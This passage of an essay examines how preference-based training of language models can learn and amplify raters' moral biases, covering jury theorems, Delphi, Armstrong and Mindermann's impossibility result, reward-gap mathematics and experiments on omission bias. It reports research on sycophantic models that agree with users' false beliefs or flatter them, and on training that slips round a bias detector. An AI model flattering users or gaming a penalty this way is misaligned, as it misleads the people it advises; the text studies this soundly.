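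The theorem can allow for these common influences if we assume that voters are independent once we hold fixed everything that affects them all. But then p must be above one half in every such set of circumstances, including the misleading ones. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no single notion of probability justifies both competence and independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann present a later theorem with weaker premises. It assumes only that p is more often above one half by a given amount than below it by the same amount. Under this theorem, larger groups are more reliable, but their reliability levels off below 1.

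Suppose each rater has a 60 per cent chance of being right on four fifths of moral questions and a 40 per cent chance on the rest. A single rater is right 56 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 101 raters is right about 79 per cent of the time, and no panel can exceed 80 per cent. Enlarging the panel helps considerably at first, but only on questions where the raters already tend to be right, and a large panel is almost always wrong on the remaining fifth.

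Agreement among raters is not reliable evidence that they are right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of panels of 14 advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisers are independent, they are all wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, about once in 66. Errors in real panels may be correlated differently, but a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence when raters tend to make the same mistakes.

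### What diversity can repair

Recruiting raters from different countries, professions and religions helps when their biases differ. If half the raters in the vaccine example lean against acting by 0.9 and the other half lean towards it by 0.9, 60 per cent of all ratings favour vaccinating. The learned gap is +0.41, close to the reflective value of 0.5. Diversity can reduce the effect of a bias towards one's own nation or party in this way, since people from other nations or parties often have the opposite bias.

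It also helps if enough raters are free of the bias. When half of them are, 51 per cent of ratings favour vaccinating, which is only just a majority for the right answer. When fewer than about 45 per cent are, most ratings favour the wrong one. So diversity helps little against a bias that nearly everyone has. Raters from many professions and countries may still change their verdicts with the order of the cases, as trained philosophers did in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments. A developer can randomise the order, which makes that bias more like noise. Omission bias is harder to randomise, because whether an answer recommends acting is part of its content.

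Panels can also benefit from having members of unequal ability. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a panel of three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time and whose majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If two judges are instead always right and the third is right only 10 per cent of the time, the average is still 70 per cent, but the majority is always right. The advantage comes from the two excellent judges, so it seems sensible to find the best raters and give them more weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conclusion is unlikely to hold without weights that favour competent voters.

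To assign such weights, the developer has to know which raters are competent. A chess federation can learn this from game results. With preference data, developers often use agreement with other raters instead, but a shared bias makes this measure favour the biased raters. In the vaccine example, the biased majority prefers B. A biased rater agrees with the majority 60 per cent of the time, and an unbiased rater only 38 per cent. A developer who dismissed raters for disagreeing too often would therefore tend to remove the unbiased raters, whom she most needs.

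Diverse raters can be more useful if they discuss the question before they vote. One may point out that the unvaccinated child is twice as likely to die, and the others may change their minds. But the improvement comes from the argument, which the usual record of choices leaves out. Discussion also makes the votes less independent, so a confident but mistaken rater can mislead the rest.

### Delphi and the average moral judgement

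In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained directly on the moral judgements of crowds. A user could type in a description of an action and receive a verdict. Delphi judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong. The developers trained Delphi by supervised learning, without a reward model, so it learned to reproduce the written judgements in its data.

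*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) examined where the judgements used to train Delphi came from. Delphi's developers had combined five existing datasets, whose situations came partly or wholly from Reddit. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the judgements. Where the datasets recorded who these workers were, they overwhelmingly identified as white and American. Some of the judgements weren't moral ones. For example, Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", although this is unwise rather than immoral.

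Talat and colleagues argue that even a perfect version of a model like Delphi could only reproduce what its particular population thought at a particular time. Delphi's developers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues reply that telling users that an action is wrong is a normative claim, whatever the developers intended, so the system treats the average opinion as correct. They mention prejudice against Roma people, which is widespread in Europe and the majority view in some places. A model trained on representative judgements from such a place could learn the prejudice accurately.

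They contrast this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the truth. They say that an ox has a single weight that anyone can verify, and that treating morality as the same kind of question is a category error. A moral realist would not accept this, but she should still worry that we have no equivalent of scales for checking moral judgments. If everyone had overestimated the ox's weight by 50 kilograms, the average would have been too high by the same amount, and weighing the ox would have exposed the mistake. The criticism of averaging therefore applies even if there are moral facts.

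Talat and colleagues propose debate instead of averaging. They point out that slavery and the persecution of gay people once had wide support, and that views changed because dissenters contested them. Debate can also go wrong, and its outcome is still a human judgement, but it lets dissenters give reasons that can change the majority's mind. Adding their ratings to a dataset only moves the average slightly.

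Delphi's public demonstration later carried a notice that people should not use its outputs as advice, and the developers removed the feature that ranked two actions against each other. Some of them later helped build Kaleido, a model that lists the values, rights and duties bearing on a situation and indicates whether each supports or opposes the action. This makes it easier to see that a case is contested. Kaleido still depends on human approval, because people judged whether the values in its training data were good.

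### Why behaviour does not separate values from errors

If averaging can't remove a shared bias, a developer might try to estimate the bias and subtract it. She would need to work out how much of the raters' behaviour reflects their values and how much reflects error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that she cannot do this from their choices alone.

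Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, habits and biases. An observer sees only her policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation, and looks for a planner and reward function that satisfy p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

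The vaccine example has at least four such explanations, shown here with the noise of the Bradley–Terry model added:

| Explanation | Value of vaccinating compared with not | How raters get from values to choices | Share who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | +0.5 | They subtract 0.9 because vaccinating is an act | 40% |
| Rational | −0.4 | They follow their values | 40% |
| Anti-rational | +0.4 | They choose against their values | 40% |
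| Indifferent | 0 | They have a habit of leaning towards omissions by 0.4 | 40% |

The last three resemble what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour. In their version, the perfectly rational agent values doing what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other. The perfectly anti-rational agent has the opposite values and always picks the action she values least. The indifferent agent values nothing and still acts as she does.

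Asking more questions won't settle which explanation of a person's behaviour is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is no further behaviour to discover. The remaining ambiguity is worse than the ones researchers already knew about. For example, not knowing the scale of the rewards is harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, but mistaking their sign can be very harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the person's rationality, an AI system can't rule out losing at least half as much value as it would lose in the worst case.

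The anti-rational explanation sounds absurd, but scientists cannot reject it the way they normally reject absurd explanations, by choosing a simpler one that fits the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that already describes a person's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that she values doing exactly that, so the degenerate explanations are among the simplest available. Any explanation also has an opposite of roughly the same length, which reverses both the person's values and the way she acts on them. For example, the opposite of the explanation that parents love their children and mostly act accordingly is that they hate their children and mostly act against that hatred.

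Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify which departures from the person's values are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human error would have to include such details.

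This last claim is open to doubt. A reasonable account of human behaviour would certainly be long, but there may be no shorter way to describe what a human brain does. The argument also seems to count against physics, where "everything happened exactly as it did" is a degenerate theory that fits all the evidence, yet physicists still find laws. But physicists mostly want to predict what will happen, and a developer could also predict her raters' choices without knowing what they value. Her difficulty is deciding which part of the predicted behaviour the system should keep. Even if the objection is right, the opposite twins remain. One twin may be a few lines shorter than the other, but which one is shorter can depend on the programming language, and that is no evidence about what anyone values.

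A developer who fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model is already assuming that raters are rational apart from noise, which is the second row of the table. Her reward model therefore learns that they value leaving the child unvaccinated. She can't avoid assumptions about human error by using only the data. The same is true if she uses the ratings to estimate something else, such as how much credence to give each moral theory.

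### Attempts to model rater error

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, and they suggest building some of what they call normative assumptions into the system. These are assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. People must share such assumptions, because they regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, and behaviour alone can't justify these judgements.

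Nearly everybody would accept some assumptions, but these mostly settle cases that nobody was worried about. A developer could assume that parents generally want their children to live, which rules out the hateful twin, or that the order of two answers doesn't affect which is better. To recover the +0.5 in the vaccine example, however, she would have to assume that causing a death is no worse, or at least not much worse, than allowing one, and people dispute this.

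She could instead model a known bias explicitly. For instance, she could add a term for omission bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the raters' choices depend on their values minus a penalty for acting. If separate experiments put the penalty at 0.9, adding it back changes the learned gap from −0.4 to +0.5. But that correction is right only if the whole penalty is a mistake, and such experiments measure only how differently people treat acts and omissions, not how much of the difference is a mistake. If two thirds of it reflects a distinction that the raters would defend, only 0.3 should be added back, and the gap is −0.1, which changes the recommendation to the parent even though the measurements are the same.

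A less ambitious method is to give suspect ratings less influence. Many models of choice include a rationality parameter k:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

When k is large, raters nearly always choose the answer with the higher reward, and when k is 0 they choose at random. Developers usually give k one fixed value for all the data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying k to allow for cognitive biases, and reports that this improves reward learning even when the method for detecting bias is imperfect. This should help if other comparisons in the data are less biased, because the reward model can then rely more on those. Varying k can't correct the result in the vaccine example on its own, because a 40 per cent share for A implies that A has the lower reward for any positive k.

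*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that it can be impossible to tell biased users from unbiased ones by their actions alone, however long they are observed. It also proves that intervening can expose a bias that depends on what the user already believes. The main example is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The intervention is to withhold all reward for a period, whatever the user does. The result relies on a model of how the bias works and of how an unbiased user would learn. Unlike confirmation bias, omission bias needn't involve any false belief, since a rater may know exactly how many children would die and still prefer answer B.

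Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he will. Her action is the same either way, but a record of her reasoning would show whether she was attending to the cards or to Bob. For human raters, this would require knowing which brain processes represent which considerations, and somebody would still have to say which of those processes are values and which are errors.

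The most natural approach may be to show the raters that they treated acting and not acting differently, and ask whether they stand by it. This judges them by their own standards, not the developer's, as the definition of a systematic bias requires. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, however, the raters' answer is one more piece of behaviour. It helps only if we assume that people are more reliable when they assess their choices than when they make them.

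That assumption is plausible for order effects, which hardly anyone defends once they have noticed them, but it is less secure where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard principle of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Other research has found that question order affects how people assess their own values. A parent who has just read about a child killed by a vaccine may defend her preference for omission, then call that preference a mistake a week later after reading about a child killed by the disease. A developer who relies on such reports has to decide which to believe.

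## How training and use can enlarge a learned bias

In the vaccine example, 60 per cent of raters chose answer B, which recommends leaving the child unvaccinated, so the reward model scores such answers 0.4 higher than answers recommending the vaccine. When developers optimise a language model against these scores, it can come to favour omission much more strongly than the raters did. Its answers may then influence the moral views of its users, some of whom will rate the answers of later versions. The amplification during training follows mathematically, and researchers have observed it in real models. Experiments support parts of the feedback loop through users, but the full loop is still a hypothesis.

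### From reward to behaviour

For a single prompt, the training objective introduced earlier, average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, is:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the base policy and is 0 when the two are identical. A larger β makes the penalty smaller.

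The best policy is again the base policy reweighted by reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = [ln(π_β(y)/π_base(y)) + ln Z]/β. Substituting this into the objective turns it into:

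$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}$$

The first term is the same for every policy π. The second subtracts the divergence between π and π_β, which is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π_β.

Suppose that the base policy recommends for and against the vaccine equally often. For simplicity, suppose also that every answer against the vaccine gets the same reward and every answer in favour gets 0.4 less. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of a recommendation against the vaccine by e^(0.4β). The share of such recommendations rises from 50 per cent to about 60 per cent at β = 1, 88 per cent at β = 5 and 98 per cent at β = 10.

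At β = 1, the model recommends omission as often as the raters preferred it. When β is large, the model almost always recommends the majority's choice, even if the raters were split 60–40. Repeated training can have the same effect. If developers use the trained model as the base policy for its successor and keep the same reward model, the values of β add, so two rounds at β = 5 are equivalent to one at β = 10.

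### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result about how optimisation changes behaviour. Let g(y) be a number that describes some feature of an answer, such as 1 if it recommends against the vaccine and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g changes by:

$$E_{\pi_\beta}[g] - E_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

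The covariance is positive if answers with higher g tend to have higher e^(βr). So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the base policy's answers that show it receive larger multipliers, on average, than those that don't.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the result takes a form that is easier to use. If p is the share of the base policy's answers that show the behaviour, that share changes by:

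$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here m₁ is the average multiplier among answers that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average among those that don't. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is approximately:

$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

The last bracket is the difference between the two groups' average rewards, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. Under weak optimisation, the behaviour becomes more common if the gap is positive and less common if it is negative. With a gap of 0.4, p = 0.5 and β = 1, the formula predicts a rise of 10 percentage points, which matches the rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

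The mean gap can be a poor guide under strong optimisation, because a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose that all answers against the vaccine have a reward of 0.4. Of the answers in favour, 99 in 100 have a reward of 0, but one in 100 is exceptionally well argued and has a reward of 2. The average reward still favours omission, and at β = 1 recommendations against the vaccine rise to 58 per cent. At β = 5 they fall to 3 per cent, because the exceptional answers now outweigh the rest. Similarly, a few very polished arguments for omission could make it dominant even if answers in favour of the vaccine score higher on average.

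Sampling several answers and returning the one with the highest reward has a similar effect. In the simplified example, where every answer against the vaccine outscores every answer in favour, the user receives a recommendation against it unless all the samples recommend it. With four samples, the share of recommendations against the vaccine rises from 50 to 94 per cent. A lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 0.4, because this method uses only the ranking of the answers. In practice, the rewards of the two kinds of answer overlap, which makes the rise smaller.

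Optimisation barely affects a behaviour when the base policy is already confident, because the factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. If the base policy always recommends the vaccine, optimisation has no other answer to make more likely. If the base policy is only nearly certain, its behaviour can still change substantially when β is large. For example, if it recommends omission 1 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.4 raises this to 1.5 per cent at β = 1, 7 per cent at β = 5 and 36 per cent at β = 10.

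Mistakes are also harder to correct when the base policy is confident in them. If it has learned from its training text to recommend omission almost every time, later feedback in favour of the vaccine will hardly change its answers unless the pressure is strong. On contested moral questions the base policy may well be divided, and a small reward gap then has its greatest effect.

### Measurements of the reward gap

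Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used general-knowledge questions that hinted at the user's opinion. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that she thinks so but isn't sure. In other prompts, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, instructing the language model to support the user in 64 of them and to be accurate in the other 64. They compared the average rewards of the two sets.

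Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and a lower one on the rest. As the researchers sampled more answers and kept the best, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

Answers written to support the user, as instructed, may also sound warmer or more assertive. The researchers did not control for length or tone, so part of the gap may reflect style. Deployed systems often use much larger reward models, which may have smaller gaps. The sampling result is more reliable because it shows that a gap measured on one set of answers predicts how selection changes another set.

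### What carries over to moral questions

The theorem applies to moral answers as well as trivia because it requires only a reward and a measurable feature of the answers. A developer can count how often a model recommends not acting before and after optimisation, without asking anyone to approve of the recommendation. If the rate rises from 50 to 98 per cent, she knows that training has amplified the model's tendency to recommend not acting.

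The developer does not yet know whether this change is a fault. Shapira and colleagues could limit their analysis to false beliefs because the trivia questions had known answers. The vaccine question has no known answer, and the same mathematics would describe a model becoming kinder because raters prefer kindness. To call the change drift, she has to say what the raters would endorse on reflection. Even if they would still favour omission, a 98 per cent preference for it may misrepresent them, since 40 per cent of their choices went the other way.

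The developer also has to choose the right feature to measure. If raters like answers that side with the user, training may lead the model to encourage vaccination when a parent wants it and discourage it when she doesn't. The model could keep advising against vaccination 50 per cent of the time overall while agreeing with users more often. Shapira and colleagues point out that balancing a dataset between opposing opinions does not remove such a bias, because agreement can earn a higher reward on both sides.

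### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward before optimisation. On prompts that contain a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from every answer that agrees with it. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its rate in the base policy is:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty exactly cancels any increase in agreement that optimisation would cause, and is 0 if there would be none. Applied to omission in the vaccine example, it would be 0.4 at every value of β, and recommendations against the vaccine would stay at 50 per cent. It would not change the relative probabilities of answers on the same side, so training could still favour the clearer ones. Of all policies that do not increase agreement, the corrected policy is the closest, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the one that ordinary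 optimisation would produce.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested this exact correction. They cite earlier experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an estimate of agreement from the reward and found that the selected answers became less sycophantic.

The penalty requires a detector for the unwanted behaviour, so a developer can use it only against behaviour she has already identified. A developer who doesn't suspect an omission bias won't build a detector for it, and a detector for agreement won't find it. The detector must also keep working when the model is trained against it. If it penalises only explicit advice against vaccinating, training may favour answers that tell the parent there is no hurry to decide, which could have the same effect on her child.

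On moral questions, it is also unclear where to apply the penalty. A developer who penalised every recommendation not to act would discourage the model from telling people not to drive drunk. She needs to identify the cases where the raters' preference for inaction is a mistake, which requires someone's moral judgement.

Even a perfectly targeted penalty only prevents optimisation from adding to the bias. It restores the base policy's behaviour, including any bias that policy already had. In the vaccine example, the raters would favour vaccinating by 0.5 on reflection. A reward model that captured this preference would reduce recommendations against the vaccine to 38 per cent at β = 1, whereas the penalty leaves them at 50 per cent.

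### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Removing one bias may create or strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues demonstrated this with answer length in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token (usually a word or part of one). They compared two penalty strengths with no penalty, running each setup four times.

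As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change, but the model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty had left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. A likely explanation is that qualifications add length, so a model trained to be brief drops them and sounds more certain than it should.

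Researchers usually check a correction by scoring the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check cannot reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the problem elsewhere. They construct four cases that differ only in the base policy. The scores are identical in all four, so even a tester who knows the true quality of every answer in the set cannot tell the cases apart. After training, one correction has succeeded, another has succeeded but strengthened a different bias, a third has only strengthened a different bias, and the fourth has gone too far and made the answers worse. The check fails because optimisation changes which answers the model gives, and the fixed set doesn't represent the new ones.

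They found the same problem when they retested a published correction for length. Across a whole set of prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer answers.

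One study's remedy is to train or select with the corrected reward, then measure both the true quality of the resulting answers and other features that the correction might have affected. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed in the study came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

This remedy is harder to apply in ethics. The damage was visible on the trivia questions because they had correct answers, but nothing comparable would show that moral advice had become worse. Suppose a developer penalises recommendations against the vaccine, and the highest-scoring answers in favour also assure the parent that she could never be to blame for the result. The penalty moves probability towards answers in favour, and the flattering ones gain the most. Recommendations against the vaccine would fall, as intended, but the developer would notice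 the flattery only if she measured it.

Features of moral answers vary together in real models. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people who, in other users' opinion, had behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A penalty on length might therefore encourage a model to side with the user, but sycophancy did not change significantly when they trained a model with such a penalty.

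### How advice changes the people who receive it

We have assumed so far that raters' views stay the same. But many people who rate AI answers also use AI systems, and some developers collect ratings directly from users. If a model that favours omission persuades its users to favour it too, the next reward model could learn a larger gap in favour of omission from their ratings.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether a chatbot's advice affects moral verdicts. In December 2022 they repeatedly asked ChatGPT, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of them, followed by either a version of Switch or a version of Push in which a large stranger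 stands on a bridge. They told some participants that the advice came from a chatbot and others that it came from a moral adviser.

Participants were more likely to accept the sacrifice if the advice had argued for it. In the bridge case, the advice determined which verdict the majority gave. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Eighty per cent of participants said they would have reached the same verdict without advice. But the verdicts participants said they would have given without it still differed according to the advice they had read, so many must have underestimated its influence. Developers therefore cannot rely on asking raters whether they were affected.

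Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards what the advice was and who had given it. They had announced this rule in advance, but it may have excluded people who paid little attention to the advice, and so made the advice seem more influential than it would be in ordinary use. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows that opposite advice leads to different verdicts, but not how far either kind moved people from the views they already held.

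Each person was randomly assigned one side's argument to read, and the two groups moved apart. Some people may have changed their minds because the argument was good, but the two groups cannot both have moved towards the right answer. Because ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent, its effects on a large population would partly cancel out, whereas a model that recommends omission 98 per cent of the time would influence nearly all its users in the same direction.

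Ikeda (2024) followed up this work in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, which reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but some decisions were harder to sway, particularly those based on negative emotions.

Flattering advice is more likely to have a consistent effect, because each user receives much the same message. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the other, they discussed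 a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical. The table shows the difference between the flattering and critical conditions on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
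| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattering advice. Participants who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less, but it affected their judgement just as much.

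The participants also rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher, and in the live chats and one of the imagined conflicts they were 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. If developers train on such ratings, the reward model will learn to favour flattery even if no user's moral views change. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who asked also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

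Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often thought replies intended as neutral were approving. The differences in the table may therefore come partly from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, nobody had independently established who was at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have done little wrong. The experiments measured judgements and intentions straight after the advice, mostly among Americans with an average age of 38. They don't show how long the effects last or whether people would go on to rate other moral answers differently.

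### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that AI models and users could influence each other in a way that fixes a population's beliefs in place. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person makes a new, imperfect observation. The system combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which each person then combines with their own observations.

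The people make one mistake, which is to treat the announcement as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier beliefs. A person who leaned towards a high estimate hears the system lean the same way, partly because of her, and becomes more confident. The system learns her increased confidence and passes it on to everyone. Whether this process runs away depends on how much people and the system trust one another. If N is the number of people plus the system, λ₁ is the system's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the system, beliefs lock in when:

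$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

A trust of 0.1 means giving another's stated confidence a tenth of its face value. The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence is multiplied each time it passes from the people to the system and back. If the factor is 0.9, recycled confidence fades, new observations eventually dominate and everyone converges on the truth. If it is 1.1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new observations add only a fixed amount per round, so early errors are never corrected. In simulations with a factor of 1.1, every run settled on a false estimate. With 100 people and one system, the factor exceeds 1 when both levels of trust are slightly above 0.1.

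Qiu and colleagues note that large populations don't necessarily cross the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They add that fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people, among other forces, work against lock-in. Fact-checking offers less protection on moral questions, where people may agree about the facts and still be mistaken about what to do.

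The theorem does not establish how far the locked-in belief is from the truth, so the result is less alarming than it first appears. The model assumes that people's observations are scattered around the true value with no shared bias, so the average of a large group's early observations may already be very accurate. If people do share a bias, they can settle on the wrong answer even without a feedback loop. A loop would then make them too confident and prevent later observations from changing their minds. For example, if users began to reconsider their view of omissions, the system would keep repeating their old view.

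Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of a small language model different opinions on a contested topic and had them consult another copy. They presented this copy as an expert, but it drew its opinions from the group. The copies began in two camps on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court sooner, and after 200 rounds they held almost the same view. This shows that the mechanism can work among language models instructed to trust an authority. People may be more stubborn, and they also talk to one another.

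The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After new versions were released, the range of concepts in users' messages sometimes dropped suddenly and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In some cases the range increased. A new release can also change who uses a system and what they use it for. And a narrower range of concepts does not show that people's moral views have converged.

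Even if a model's answers influence later ratings, the effect may level off. Suppose that users' preference for omission is 0.4 plus half the amount by which the model's omission rate exceeds 50 per cent, and that developers train every version at β = 5 from the same base policy, which recommends omission half the time. The first version recommends omission 88 per cent of the time, the second 95 per cent and all later ones about 96 per cent. Most of the increase comes from optimising the first version, and users' changing views add relatively little.

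Researchers could test for such a loop directly by randomly assigning some raters to use the model for several weeks and others to avoid it. Some time later, both groups would compare the same moral answers without seeing any advice. If a reward model trained on the first group's choices favoured omission by a larger margin than one trained on the second group's, the model's influence would have lasted long enough to enter its successor's training data. Comparing each new version with fresh ratings from its users would not reveal the loop, because the model and the ratings would have shifted together.

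## What has been measured in trained models

Several teams have tested publicly used language models for these biases. Most gave a model a moral dilemma, changed a feature that should not matter, and checked whether the verdict changed. Some also asked people the same questions. The results leave little doubt that the biases exist, but it is much less clear which part of training produces them.

### A preference for inaction and for the word "no"

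Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. Both the models and the people received 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

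The models were more altruistic than the people in the collective action problems, and endorsed inaction more often in the other 13. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so respect for moral rules alone would not explain the preference. For example, they tended to favour the status quo when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health.

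The second study, which was preregistered and had 474 new participants, tested whether the models were responding to inaction or only to the wording. Suppose a user is on an important call when her roommate has a serious problem. If she asks whether to leave the call, "no" tells her to stay, but if she asks whether to stay, "no" tells her to leave. A model that recommends staying 80 per cent of the time under one wording and 50 per cent under the other has a yes-no bias of 30 percentage points. Averaging the two wordings removes that bias. To measure omission bias as well, researchers need a version in which helping requires no action, for instance because the user is already with her roommate and the call has not started.

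Both biases appeared in the models, while the human answers stayed fairly stable across equivalent wordings. The third study, with 491 participants, found the same in everyday conflicts adapted from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for both effects:

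| Measure | People | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the altruistic option when it required action | About half the time | About half the time |
| Chose the altruistic option when it required no action | About half the time | 99.25% on average |
| Difference between "yes" and "no" wordings | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

These figures give a rough estimate of the omission bias on the reward scale used earlier. An option that a model chooses half the time has log odds of 0, and one it chooses 99.25 per cent of the time has log odds of about 4.9. If altruism has the same appeal in both versions, and inaction adds as much to the altruistic option's log odds in one as it subtracts in the other, the appeal of altruism and the bonus for inaction are both about 2.4. In the vaccine example, the assumed penalty for acting was only 0.9. The estimate is rough because it averages over different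 models and dilemmas, and because near 100 per cent a small change in the share makes a large difference to the log odds.

People showed some omission bias in the earlier dilemmas, but hardly any in the everyday ones. A model that had copied these participants would therefore have shown neither bias in the third study.

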